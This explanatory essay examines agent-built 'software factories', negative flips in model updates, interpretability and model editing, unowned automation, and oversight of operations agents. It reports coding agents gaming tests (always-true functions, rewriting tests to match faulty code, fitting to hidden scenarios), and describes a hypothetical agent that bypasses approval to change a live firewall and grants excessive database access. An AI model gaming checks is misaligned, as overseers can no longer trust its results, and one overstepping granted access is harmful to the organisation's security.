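StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, set up a three-person AI team in July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, describes the team's two rules, that people must not write code and must not review it. Instead, people write specifications and descriptions of how customers will use the product, and agents work on the software until it meets them. On its website, StrongDM compares the code to the numerical weights inside a trained model, which engineers judge by the model's behavior rather than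 by reading them.

Ordinary tests did not support this arrangement for long. The agents found shortcuts, such as a function that always returns "true", which can satisfy a narrow test and do nothing useful. An agent that can edit the tests can also change them to match faulty code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which are complete stories of a user trying to get something done, and often stored them outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside team to attack the product. A language model judges the results, and the team tracks what it calls satisfaction:

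satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed

The team's software works with Okta, Slack, Jira and three Google services. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build imitations of these services. According to Willison, the agents used the services' public documentation, and the team required the imitations to be compatible with widely used client libraries for the real services.

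Without review, StrongDM has to trust that its scenarios cover what customers do, that the imitations behave like the real services, and that the judging model recognizes a bad result. These safeguards can fail together. If an agent misreads Okta's documentation on suspended users and builds the mistake into both the product and the imitation, every scenario could pass while a suspended employee keeps access to the real system. The client libraries help catch such mistakes because other people wrote them, but only in behavior that the libraries exercise. A satisfaction score of 97% also doesn't show whether the other 3% of runs produced a badly worded message or gave the wrong person access.

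Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the same concern about judging. A human tester brings different assumptions from the programmer's, and some of that difference is lost when the same kind of model writes and evaluates the code. Hiding the scenarios from the agents makes cheating harder, but it helps less if the agents learn their scores and try again many times, because they can gradually fit the software to scenarios they have never read.

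McCarthy says that since an October 2024 update to Claude 3.5, long agent runs have begun to compound correctness rather than error. The benchmarks mostly found decline, but they do not refute him, because their agents could not run the hidden tests and correct themselves. StrongDM's agents can try scenarios repeatedly and correct themselves. McCarthy's account does not prove his claim either, because it includes no data on defect rates or outages and no comparison with reviewed code. Willison saw working demonstrations in October 2025, three months after the team started, and found them impressive. He doubted that many businesses could afford the $1,000 a day in model use per engineer that McCarthy sets as a minimum.

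Little has emerged since about how the factory fared. On 5 March 2026, a month after McCarthy's post, the security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM. The announcement, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026), praises StrongDM's access controls but does not mention how its engineers build them, so the purchase is weak evidence about how well their method works.

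Other factories keep people involved. Shrivu's *Designing Software for Software Factories* describes one at an enterprise software company where people still review work at certain stages. The aim is for the system to learn enough from each review that it needs fewer of them. His team counts how often a request fails and falls back to a process involving people, which shows how much the company still needs its engineers. As that count falls, the engineers get less practice at taking over.

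### Keeping the specification and replacing the code

There is less reason to preserve code that nobody reads. In regenerative software, an organization keeps its specifications and tests, and has agents rewrite the code whenever the software needs to change. According to Willison, StrongDM released its coding agent, Attractor, as three specification files without any code, and told readers to give the files to a coding agent of their choice. The team released another of its tools in the usual way, as about 32,000 lines of code in three programming languages.

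Naur advised replacing a dead program, assuming that the programmers would come to understand the new one by writing it. When an agent does the rewriting, the organization replaces code its people don't understand with new code they don't understand either, so the comprehension debt stays about the same. They can safely leave it that way only if the specification and tests cover everything users rely on.

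That condition is hard to meet. The first step of CodeThread was a small regeneration. An agent rewrote missing functions from a description, and the existing tests all passed. But the new functions sometimes handled errors differently from the originals, which made later work fail. The same could happen to the payment function that stops after three attempts. If no specification or test mentions the limit, an agent may rewrite the function to allow five attempts, and nobody may notice until the bank starts blocking payments.

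An old system that still runs can supply some of the missing requirements. Mechanical Orchard, a company that sells rewrites of old systems, argues on its page *The Software Dark Factory* that this work is well suited to agents because engineers can compare the new system's behavior with the old one's. In the payment example, they could send the same declined card to both versions and notice the extra attempts, but only if they thought to test a declined card or replayed enough real traffic to include one. They would also have to decide, without help from the old code, which of the old system's oddities are errors and which ones customers depend on.

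### When agents cannot maintain it either

An organization could end up with software that neither its people nor its agents can change safely. This might start when an agent alters behavior that no test covers. Later agents treat the change as correct, build on it, copy its logic into other modules and write tests for it. By the time a customer complains, a repair in one place breaks three others. The staff cannot say which behavior was intended, and each agent they try produces a fix that passes the tests but causes a new complaint.

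In the experiments, agents rarely repaired failures they had inherited and sometimes extended them. The best combination of system and model in SWE-Maintain kept everything working through all three changes in only 24% of sequences. Three changes to a small project are very little compared with years of work on a commercial system.

There is also evidence that the decline is avoidable. On the 325 later tasks that agents fully solved from both starting points, they used about 3% more text when starting from their own code than from the developers', and working agent code was as good a base as human code. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend running the tests from all earlier tasks after every change, so that an agent can repair a failure before others build on it. None of these studies describes a production system that has become impossible to maintain, and stronger models may be able to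 maintain code that today's models cannot.

Restoring an older version would get a broken service running again, but the organization would lose whatever it had added since, and it could not safely change the old version either. Regenerating the code from its specification would work only if the specification is sound. Otherwise someone has to work out from customers, contracts and records what the system is supposed to do, and rebuild it.

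## Trained neural networks, which nobody maintains by reading

StrongDM compares its code to trained neural networks, which get their behavior from numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Programmers write a training program to set the weights instead of choosing them by hand. The program gives the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In Naur's terms, nobody has ever had a theory of the resulting network. Engineers nevertheless keep such networks working and improve them for years, so these networks are a good test of how far an organization can get without reading what it runs.

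### Repairing an invoice classifier

Suppose a company uses a neural network to screen invoices for fraud, and it keeps rejecting genuine ones from sole traders, whose invoices are often handwritten and have no tax number. In ordinary code, a programmer could look for the rule responsible and add an exception. The network's rejections come from a huge number of weights acting together rather than from such a rule, and the same weights help decide every other invoice.

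A toy model with three weights shows why this makes repairs risky. It adds 0.6 for a missing tax number, 0.5 for handwriting and 0.5 for new bank details, and rejects any invoice that scores 1 or more. There are two obvious ways to stop it rejecting the sole traders:

| Invoice | Original score | Tax number weight cut to 0.4 | Handwriting weight cut to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine: no tax number, handwritten | 1.1, rejected | 0.9, accepted | 0.9, accepted |
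| Fraudulent: no tax number, new bank details | 1.1, rejected | 0.9, accepted | 1.1, rejected |
| Fraudulent: handwritten, new bank details | 1.0, rejected | 1.0, rejected | 0.8, accepted |

Each repair lets one fraudulent invoice through. Cutting the handwriting weight to 0.3 and raising the bank details weight to 0.7 gets all three invoices right, but only someone who had checked all three would know to make both changes. In a real network the weights have no labels, so engineers let the training program search for a good combination. The program can preserve the network's ability to catch those kinds of fraud only if the training examples include them.

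The engineers therefore work on the network from outside. They test it on many invoices, changing one detail at a time to see whether the handwriting or the missing tax number causes the rejections. Then they add correctly labelled invoices from sole traders to the training data. They can retrain the network from scratch or fine-tune it, which means continuing to train the existing network on a smaller set of examples. Before releasing the new version, they compare its decisions with the old one's. If the new version causes trouble in use, they roll back to the old weights.

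### "Changing anything changes everything"

The best-known early account of this problem is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), in which Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google. They called the problem the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the invoice company adds the supplier's country as an input and retrains, the network may start to treat handwriting differently, although nobody intended this. The principle also covers changes to the training settings and the choice of examples.

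The effects can spread to other software. Suppose the finance department has a program that forecasts payments from the classifier's scores, which it reads from a log file. The classifier's engineers don't know about the program. When they repair the scores for sole traders, the forecasts go wrong, because someone had tuned the program to the faulty scores. Sculley and colleagues call such programs undeclared consumers, and warn that they can make any change to a model difficult, even an improvement.

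Engineers may be tempted to train a small second model to correct the classifier's decisions on sole traders instead of changing the classifier itself. The second model depends on the classifier's mistakes, so a later improvement to the classifier can make the combined result worse. With several such models, each correcting the last, engineers may be unable to improve any one of them without making the whole system worse.

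The paper offers lessons from practice and does not measure how often these problems occur. Most of its remedies help engineers notice or contain a change. They can measure results separately for each kind of invoice, restrict who may use the scores, keep a frozen copy of the old version until they have checked the new one, and set an alarm for when the classifier rejects far more invoices than usual.

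### How much an update breaks

Researchers now measure the damage by counting negative flips, the cases that an old version got right and a new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is:

negative flip rate = cases right before and wrong now ÷ cases right before

Average accuracy can hide these losses. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a toy example in which two updates to a classifier produce the same net change in accuracy, but one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks three in ten.

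The losses can be large in practice. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of openly available language models. When Qwen2.5 gave way to Qwen3, accuracy on a set of 3,000 multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 percentage points. But the new model gave wrong answers to 365 of the 1,245 questions that the old one had answered correctly, a negative flip rate of 29.3%. It must also have correctly answered about 430 questions that the old one had got wrong. Across five updates, the negative flip rate on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 24.7% to 29.3%. On two sets of short programming tasks, it ranged from 10% to 25%.

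These models were small, with seven to nine billion weights, and the researchers did not let them reason at length before answering. On the multiple-choice questions, the old model had given many of the lost answers with low confidence, so some were probably lucky guesses. Lucky guesses explain much less of the loss on programming tasks, where low confidence did not reliably predict which answers the update would break.

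Engineers can reduce negative flips, for example by training the new model both to answer correctly and to imitate the old model's outputs. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes this approach and another, which keeps the old model running and chooses between the two models' answers case by case. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of cases that looked riskiest back to the old model. This repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips in their three trials, but it also discarded correct answers from the new model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third. They chose the warning signs for picking risky cases after seeing the results, so the method might do worse on a company's new update.

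### What researchers can read in a network

Engineers might need less trial and error if they could see how a network reaches a decision. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work this out from the network's internal computations. One of its clearest results comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

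Single neurons in such a model usually serve many unrelated purposes. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They then traced which features influenced which others when the model completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check that the original model worked this way too, they suppressed its Texas features and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento".

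This is close to what a maintainer wants, since the researchers found an intermediate step and predicted the effect of changing it. But they changed it only while the model processed one sentence, which is not a lasting repair. They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route, so repairing one route might leave the other in place.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained researcher usually needed one or two hours to get the overall picture for a prompt, plus time to verify it. They also warn that a safety audit with these tools would very likely miss important computations, so finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

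In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to a commentary by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the researchers found internal representations that a model can put into words, in a band of its middle layers. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain in which people can describe only a small part of what their brains are doing. If the same is true of models, engineers could learn something from these representations about what a model is working on, but a fault could still lie in the processing outside them.

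Slow progress towards complete explanations has changed some researchers' plans. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to looking for methods, sometimes simple ones, that demonstrably help with particular safety problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, finds that most of the detailed analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks.

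AI agents may eventually do much of this work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had agents explain the parts of 84 small, mostly artificial circuits by forming and testing hypotheses. The researchers call the agents promising but say that reliably checking the explanations remains the main obstacle.

### Editing a network directly

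Researchers can also change a chosen fact in a network without retraining it. A well-known method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, alters one of the network's weight matrices, W. When the network processes a subject such as Albania, that part of it receives a list of numbers k and outputs Wk. ROME chooses two further lists of numbers, u and v, and changes the matrix so that:

new output = Wk + u × (v · k)

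The term v · k measures how much k overlaps with v. The researchers choose v so that the overlap is large for the subject they want to edit, and u so that the added term produces the new fact. Any other subject whose k overlaps with v also gets a different output. Avoiding this completely requires zero overlap for everything else the network handles, which is hard to arrange.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) made ten factual edits to a Llama model with eight billion weights and looked for side effects. A standard test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. The researchers then compared longer answers from the original and edited models. One language model proposed descriptions of how the answers differed, and another tried to use each description to tell whether the original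 or the edited model had written previously unseen answers.

The edited model often brought up politics in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and presented entertainers as political figures. One of the edits was about Tirana, Albania's capital. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception, though none of the edits was meant to change this. The differences were real but often subtle. On one set of prompts, the descriptions that passed the test ranked a random pair of answers correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten edits to one model are too few to establish how common such effects are, but enough to show that a standard test can miss them.

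Other interventions have fewer effects beyond their target. Pope and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its expressed values had barely changed, but it left more blanks and made more mistakes when completing sentences about people and other named subjects. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) made several editing methods more precise by limiting how far an edit spreads. Even a perfectly contained edit might not help the invoice company. According to *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), ROME and the related tracing method deal mainly with factual associations and leave numerical and logical reasoning largely unexplored. A habit of rejecting handwritten invoices is a judgment spread over many cases, so the company's engineers would probably still retrain the classifier.

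### What agent-written code has in common with a trained network

The invoice company can manage its classifier without reading it as long as it keeps the training data, the training recipe (the program and settings it used), its tests and the earlier versions. With the data and recipe it can build a corrected classifier, with the tests it can check whether the correction worked, and it can run an earlier version in the meantime. Training involves randomness, and Sculley and colleagues found strict reproducibility hard to achieve. The rebuilt classifier may therefore make some different decisions, so the tests have to cover the decisions that matter.

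The company loses this control if the classifier becomes the only record of what it is supposed to do. Suppose the clerks who once checked invoices have left, and someone has deleted the old training data. An engineer then notices that the classifier rejects every invoice more than 90 days old. This could be company policy or an accident of training, and the engineer cannot find out which by inspecting the weights or asking the staff. The company could train a replacement to imitate the classifier, but the replacement would learn the 90-day limit even if it was a mistake. The same problem can occur with code, as with the payment function whose limit of three attempts came from an unrecorded phone call.

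A company also has less control when a provider owns the model. It usually has neither the weights nor the training data, so it cannot roll back once the provider withdraws the old version. The method Sheng and Lu tried for falling back on an old model would not work either, because it needs internal measurements that closed models do not expose. The company can still keep its own tests and examples and use them to judge a successor, but replacing a fine-tuned model takes further work.

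Most coding agents depend on a provider's model in this way, so an update can change how well an agent maintains a particular codebase. A newer model may be better on average and still fail at a repair its predecessor handled. The flip rates of 10% to 25% on programming tasks come from small, older models working without tools. The rates may be much lower for today's agents, which can run tests and try again. An organization can check for such failures by testing each new version on a set of past maintenance tasks before switching to it.

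People can still read source code, unlike weights. An engineer who suspects the payment function can find the number three, search for the code that uses it, and follow what happens after the third attempt, because the programming language defines what each line does. Reading everything that agents write may cost more than an organization can afford, but with current methods no number of engineers could read a large network's weights this way. An organization can also choose to read only the code that matters most. If StrongDM's scenarios missed a serious fault, its engineers could start by reading the code that decides who gets access.

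## Automation without an owner: spreadsheets, shadow IT, software robots and agent-run infrastructure

Source code usually sits in a repository where engineers can at least find it, but organizations also depend on spreadsheets, scheduled scripts and server settings that nobody has listed. Some of this is unowned automation, which an organization relies on although nobody is responsible for it or can explain it. People created plenty of it before agents existed, usually while solving a small problem of their own.

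### How a shortcut becomes a dependency

Suppose Dana, a clerk at a food wholesaler, spends an hour each morning working out what to reorder. She builds a spreadsheet that compares the warehouse's stock with the day's orders and lists what is running low. Her colleagues in purchasing ask for a copy and soon order straight from the list. Someone in finance links the cash forecast to it. Dana then adds a rule that doubles orders from one dairy, because it often delivers less than the wholesaler asked for.

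When Dana takes another job, the spreadsheet keeps working, so nobody takes it over. A year later the dairy becomes reliable, but the list still includes extra milk to make up for unreliable deliveries. The wholesaler starts throwing milk away, and nobody in purchasing knows why the list includes so much.

Nobody decided that the company should depend on Dana's spreadsheet. Each new user saved some time by relying on it and made it harder to replace. Dana had not asked the IT department, because a proper stock system would have needed a budget and several months. Her spreadsheet was shadow IT, meaning technology that staff use without the IT department's knowledge. The department could not back it up, test it or arrange a successor for Dana, because it did not know the spreadsheet existed.

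### Errors in working spreadsheets

Spreadsheets contain errors even while their authors are still around. In *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko reviewed audits of working spreadsheets. The auditors found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but that figure is probably too low because most of the older audits used methods that miss the majority of errors. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) summarizes another of Panko's counts, in which 94% of 88 spreadsheets from 13 studies between 1995 and 2004 contained at least one error.

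Even a low error rate per cell can produce such high figures. If each formula has a probability e of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a spreadsheet with n formulas contains at least one error is:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Three of the audits that Panko reviewed found errors in 1.1% to 2.5% of cells. At a rate of 1%, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing an error, and one with 300 formulas has a 95% chance. The real chance is somewhat lower because people copy formulas, so one mistake accounts for many faulty cells. Powell and colleagues later audited 50 spreadsheets and found that the average mistake affected about ten cells.

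Most of these errors do little damage. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), two professional spreadsheet auditors independently gave Panko an estimate that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one of them called "show stopper" errors. The audits don't compare spreadsheets with and without owners, so they cannot show whether ownership prevents errors. Ownership may have more effect on how long an error lasts than on whether it occurs.

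### Two failures that people blame on Excel

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, bets on whether borrowers will repay their debts. Traders in London had bought them for the bank's Chief Investment Office. The office measured its risk with a value-at-risk model, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. According to the bank's own report, quoted in Catalogue of Catastrophe's *J.P. Morgan Chase & Co*, staff had to run the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets.

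One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, although its author had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rose from 90 to 110, the spreadsheet calculated a change of 10% (20 ÷ 200) instead of 20% (20 ÷ 100). Rates therefore seemed to move half as much as they did, which probably lowered the model's estimate of risk. The bank found the error only after heavy losses led it to re-examine the model.

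The model's creator ran the spreadsheets and was in a sense their owner, but he reported to the trading side of the office, had never built such a model before, and did not get the support he asked for. The bank's reviewers noted that the manual process was "error prone" but approved the model with a plan to automate the process. The office never carried out the plan, and nobody checked whether it had.

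The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), found a wider gap in responsibility. The office went all of 2011 without a chief risk officer, and managers gave the subcommittee different answers about who had held the post that year. The portfolio also breached every risk limit that the subcommittee examined. In the subcommittee's view, the office's risk measures would have been enough to limit the losses if anyone had acted on them. Catalogue of Catastrophe therefore goes too far in attributing the loss directly to Excel. The error survived because no independent person was in charge of the model, but the traders might have disputed a correct spreadsheet's warning as well.

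England lost Covid test records in autumn 2020 for a simpler reason, a spreadsheet row limit. Laboratories sent results as text files to Public Health England, the government agency responsible. According to BBC News' *Excel* (2020), an automatic process copied them into Excel templates and then loaded them into a central system. The agency's own developers had chosen an old Excel format that holds about 65,000 rows. The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases* explains that each case took up many rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases and the process left off the rest.

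Public Health England identified the file size problem overnight on 2 October. By then, 15,841 cases from the previous eight days were missing from the daily figures, according to UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting*. Contact tracers had not received those cases either, so they were late to warn the people those patients had met.

The health secretary told Parliament that the government had decided in July to replace this process and that the work was under way, Digital Health reported, so the process was neither secret nor abandoned. But it apparently had no effective check that compared the number of cases received with the number loaded. Even a very simple check can raise an alarm if 1,500 cases arrive and only 1,400 reach the central system. An owner who knew about the row limit would have been the person most likely to add one, so unclear responsibility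 may have contributed to the failure, although the agency's explanation was purely technical.

### Software robots

After Dana left, the wholesaler might have automated the ordering as well. Suppose the dairy takes orders through a website and offers no way for other companies' software to place them directly. The wholesaler could use robotic process automation (RPA), in which a program imitates a person's clicks and typing. Each morning the software robot logs in to the website, types in the quantities from the spreadsheet and presses the order button. The robot is cheap to set up because nobody has to change the website or the stock system. But it relies on details of the website that the dairy never promised to keep.

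If the dairy renames the order button, the robot may fail to find it and stop, and the wholesaler notices when no milk arrives. A redesign can also cause a failure that nobody notices at first. If the dairy swaps two boxes that the robot fills in by position, the robot orders 40 crates of cream instead of milk and reports success. The dairy might also start giving a discount for weekly orders without changing the screen, and the robot would go on ordering every day at the higher price.

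The redesign breaks the robot whether or not it has an owner, but an owner would read the dairy's announcement and know that the robot needed attention. Without an owner, somebody first has to find the robot. It may be running on an old desktop computer under a former employee's password, and the company may learn of it only when the IT department closes that person's account and the orders stop. There are few reliable figures on how often this happens.

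An agent copes better with a redesigned page than a software robot does, because it can read the page and look for the new button. It can also work around obstacles that would stop a robot. The workaround may then become another thing the company depends on without knowing it.

### One agent-made change, from request to failure

Many companies now set up their servers with infrastructure as code instead of by hand. Engineers describe servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a tool changes the real systems to match. The files show what should exist, and their history shows who changed what. Agents can write these files just as they write other code.

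The files stop being accurate when someone changes the live systems directly, typically in a hurry during an outage. Engineers call this mismatch configuration drift. The next time the tool runs, it may undo the emergency fix. Permissions go out of date because someone grants a missing one when a program can't read a database, but nobody complains about one the program no longer needs, so it stays. Wide permissions can also do damage while they are in use. Amazon blamed them for the disruption involving its agent Kiro.

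Suppose the wholesaler's nightly sales report fails one Friday in January, and a manager asks a coding agent to get it working by Monday. The agent finds that the report program cannot reach the sales database. It opens a connection through the firewall, making the change directly on the live system because the approved route would take until Tuesday. It then creates a nightly job that copies the sales into a shared folder, where the report program can read them quickly, and gives the job permission to read the whole database. The report works, and the manager ends the session.

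In March an analyst finds the folder and bases the delivery forecast on it. In June the company buys a new reporting system and deletes the old report program, but not the nightly job, which nobody remembers. In September the company asks another agent to tidy up the network, and it closes an undocumented firewall opening. The job can no longer reach the database, but the last copy it made is still in the folder, so the forecast keeps using September's sales. The company finds out in December, when it has booked too few drivers for the Christmas rush. The job still has permission to read every customer's records, and could do so again if anyone reopened the connection.

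Most of these steps were reasonable, and the second agent was right to correct drift. The chain resembles the history of Dana's spreadsheet, except that purchasing could have asked Dana questions while she worked there. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that an agent may last only as long as a single task. If a company requires a person to register each agent first, staff will either skip the step or be delayed by it. The paper concludes that companies have to find their agents by measurement, because no manually maintained list will be complete.

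The person who made the request may not be able to help either. Sylvain Kalache, a guest on a software vendor's podcast (Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do*, 2026), points out that the code's change history still names an author, but that person may only have prompted an AI assistant.

Google tries to avoid such trails. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the company's rules for agents that work on its live services. Each agent has its own identity, separate from any employee's, and gets permissions only when it needs them. It cannot change a live system directly, but must send a request to a control program, which first simulates the change, checks that it is safe and keeps a record. With these rules, the wholesaler would have known which agent opened the firewall and why. But they would not have stopped the analyst in March from building a forecast on a folder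 meant only for the sales report.

### Surveys of agent sprawl

It is hard to say how many companies have lost track of their agents. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) call it "agent sprawl" when a company's staff use simple tools to build agents faster than the company can govern them. Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

A Deloitte survey of 3,235 senior managers in 24 countries, cited in *Context Engineering* (2026), found that only 21% of companies had a mature model for governing agents, while about 75% planned to deploy agents within two years. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites another survey, in which 14.4% of technical teams reported that agents go live with full security and IT approval. The paper infers from this that the overwhelming majority of agents enter use with no one designated as accountable for them.

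That inference is too strong, since an agent can lack one of the approvals and still have an owner. "Mature" is also a vague standard, and Deloitte sells advice on meeting it. Both surveys suggest that companies are deploying agents faster than they are learning to control them, but neither measures how many agents have no owner.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Companies have begun to give agents the job of repairing unowned automation too. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from aircraft, describes what tends to happen to the people who remain responsible. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, including the tasks that were too difficult to automate. The operator mostly watches the machines and is supposed to take over when they fail.

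Monitoring an automated plant gives operators little practice at running it. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who only monitors for long enough may lose this skill. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal operation requires.

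The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an emergency has no time for that. The operator cannot stay up to date by watching carefully either, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens.

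Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day still relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. She suggested letting operators control the plant for a short period in each shift or practice on simulators, although unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. Her final irony was that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to intervene.

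### Agents that handle outages

Most agents that researchers have tested on outages still leave the repair to people. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advise an engineer, and six investigate on their own without changing anything. The other two can change the systems they work on, both within narrow limits, but neither has been tested in a controlled comparison of how well live services recover with and without it.

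At Google, an agent called AI Operator is the first to respond to some alerts, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. It repairs minor incidents itself and asks an engineer to approve its plan for critical operations. It has run on thousands of incidents. In a randomized comparison, giving human engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to get an incident under control by 10%. Dashboards that gather the evidence automatically cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support. The paper gives no comparable figure for the repairs that AI Operator makes alone.

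An agent's successful repairs can also hide a fault. Zhao and colleagues describe a new release of a payment service that never frees some of the memory it uses, so payments gradually slow down. A restart clears the memory and restores the service's speed, but leaves the fault in place. An agent that restarted the service at every alert could keep it running for weeks without an engineer investigating. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants, where automatic controls compensate for a fault and hide the trend until they can no longer compensate.

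How much practice engineers lose depends on how many incidents there are. Suppose eight engineers share 240 incidents a year, or 30 each. If agents resolve 90% of them, 24 remain, or three each. But agents also help companies change their software more often. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026), a report on a discussion hosted by the incident-training company Uptime Labs, describes the effect with a simple relation:

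number of incidents = number of changes × probability that a change causes a failure

If the company makes four times as many changes and each is as likely to cause a failure as before, there will be 960 incidents. Agents resolve 864 and leave 96, or 12 for each engineer. That is more than three, but less than half of the original 30. The engineers also no longer handle the easy incidents, which used to teach them how the service behaves.

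The evidence that this harms engineers is mostly indirect. A blog post by Great Circle (2026) argues that an engineer who was troubleshooting a service last week will notice a discrepancy that someone who left the work to AI will miss. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and cite studies in which people who use AI or other automation become less vigilant or lose skills. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions in a row stop paying attention to them. It is a position paper, and the studies of skill loss it cites come largely from other kinds of work.

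InfoQ reports that, in research J. Paul Reed discussed, people did much better with a correct AI diagnosis than without AI, but a wrong diagnosis left them worse off than having no AI. The incidents an agent passes to an engineer are often ones it could not solve, so its suggestions about them are more likely to be wrong. An engineer with little recent practice is poorly placed to reject those suggestions.

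Papapanagiotou and colleagues disagree with the usual advice to keep engineers in practice. They call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when the work no longer suits people, and want engineers to set the limits on what agents can do instead. Their position is reasonable for routine repairs.

Google's own design still depends on the older skills. When AI Operator cannot find a cause, it hands the incident to an engineer, along with a record of its investigation. The record helps with Bainbridge's problem of the missing picture, but the engineer needs time and knowledge to check it. Engineers also have a "red button" that stops all the agents at once during a catastrophic outage. If they press it, they have to do the agents' work themselves. Google also judges its agents against a sample of past incidents for which engineers have confirmed the right repair. If engineers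 lose the ability to tell which repair is right, Google will find it harder to notice that an agent has got worse.

### Can agents clean up old automation?

Agents may also be the best available remedy for automation that people never documented. Dana's spreadsheet went unexplained because nobody had a week to trace it. An agent could open every spreadsheet on the wholesaler's shared drives, work out which files take data from which others, and flag the odd rule about the dairy. It could do the same for old scripts, software robots and server settings, and repeat this every month.

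Some organizations already use AI for similar work. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), engineers had agents follow their runbooks, the written procedures for handling incidents, and then suggest edits to them. Google's software uses engineers' chat messages, notes and commands to reconstruct what they did during an incident, which people rarely do completely by hand. Security analysts interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) use language models to interpret logs from unfamiliar equipment, and one company uses such a system to train new employees in an office with high staff turnover.

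People documented much of this automation badly or not at all, so even an incomplete inventory by an agent can be a large improvement. The inventory will leave out anything the agent has no permission to see, such as a software robot on somebody's laptop. The agent also cannot recover Dana's reason for the dairy rule if she never wrote it down.

An organization can have a good inventory and still fail to act on it. JPMorgan's reviewers had noted that the bank's spreadsheets were error prone, and the British government had decided to replace its Excel process more than two months before the first cases went missing. Neither fixed the weakness in time. If an agent gave the wholesaler a list of 3,000 unexplained scripts and permissions, someone would have to take responsibility for each one or decide to switch it off.

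Engineers often test whether a job that nobody can explain is still needed by disabling it, waiting for complaints, and deleting it if none come. At the wholesaler, that test would have been misleading, because the nightly job stopped in September and nobody complained until December. An agent that had traced who was reading the shared folder could have warned the analyst before anyone closed the connection.

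## Organizational knowledge held in agents' memory

While Dana worked at the wholesaler, purchasing could have asked her why her spreadsheet doubled the dairy's orders. Organizations lose some knowledge whenever people leave, but they survive because they also keep knowledge in other places. In a 1991 paper, *Organizational Memory*, the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson listed several. A company's procedures preserve past decisions, so a clerk who counts every delivery is applying a lesson that somebody once learned, perhaps without knowing what the lesson was. Culture, job roles and office layout can carry such lessons too, and former employees and outside records hold more.

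People also need to know where to look. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" to describe how couples divide up remembering. One partner might keep track of birthdays while the other knows when the car needs servicing, and each knows what to ask the other. At the wholesaler, a new buyer with a question about the cheese supplier soon learns to ask Priya in accounts.

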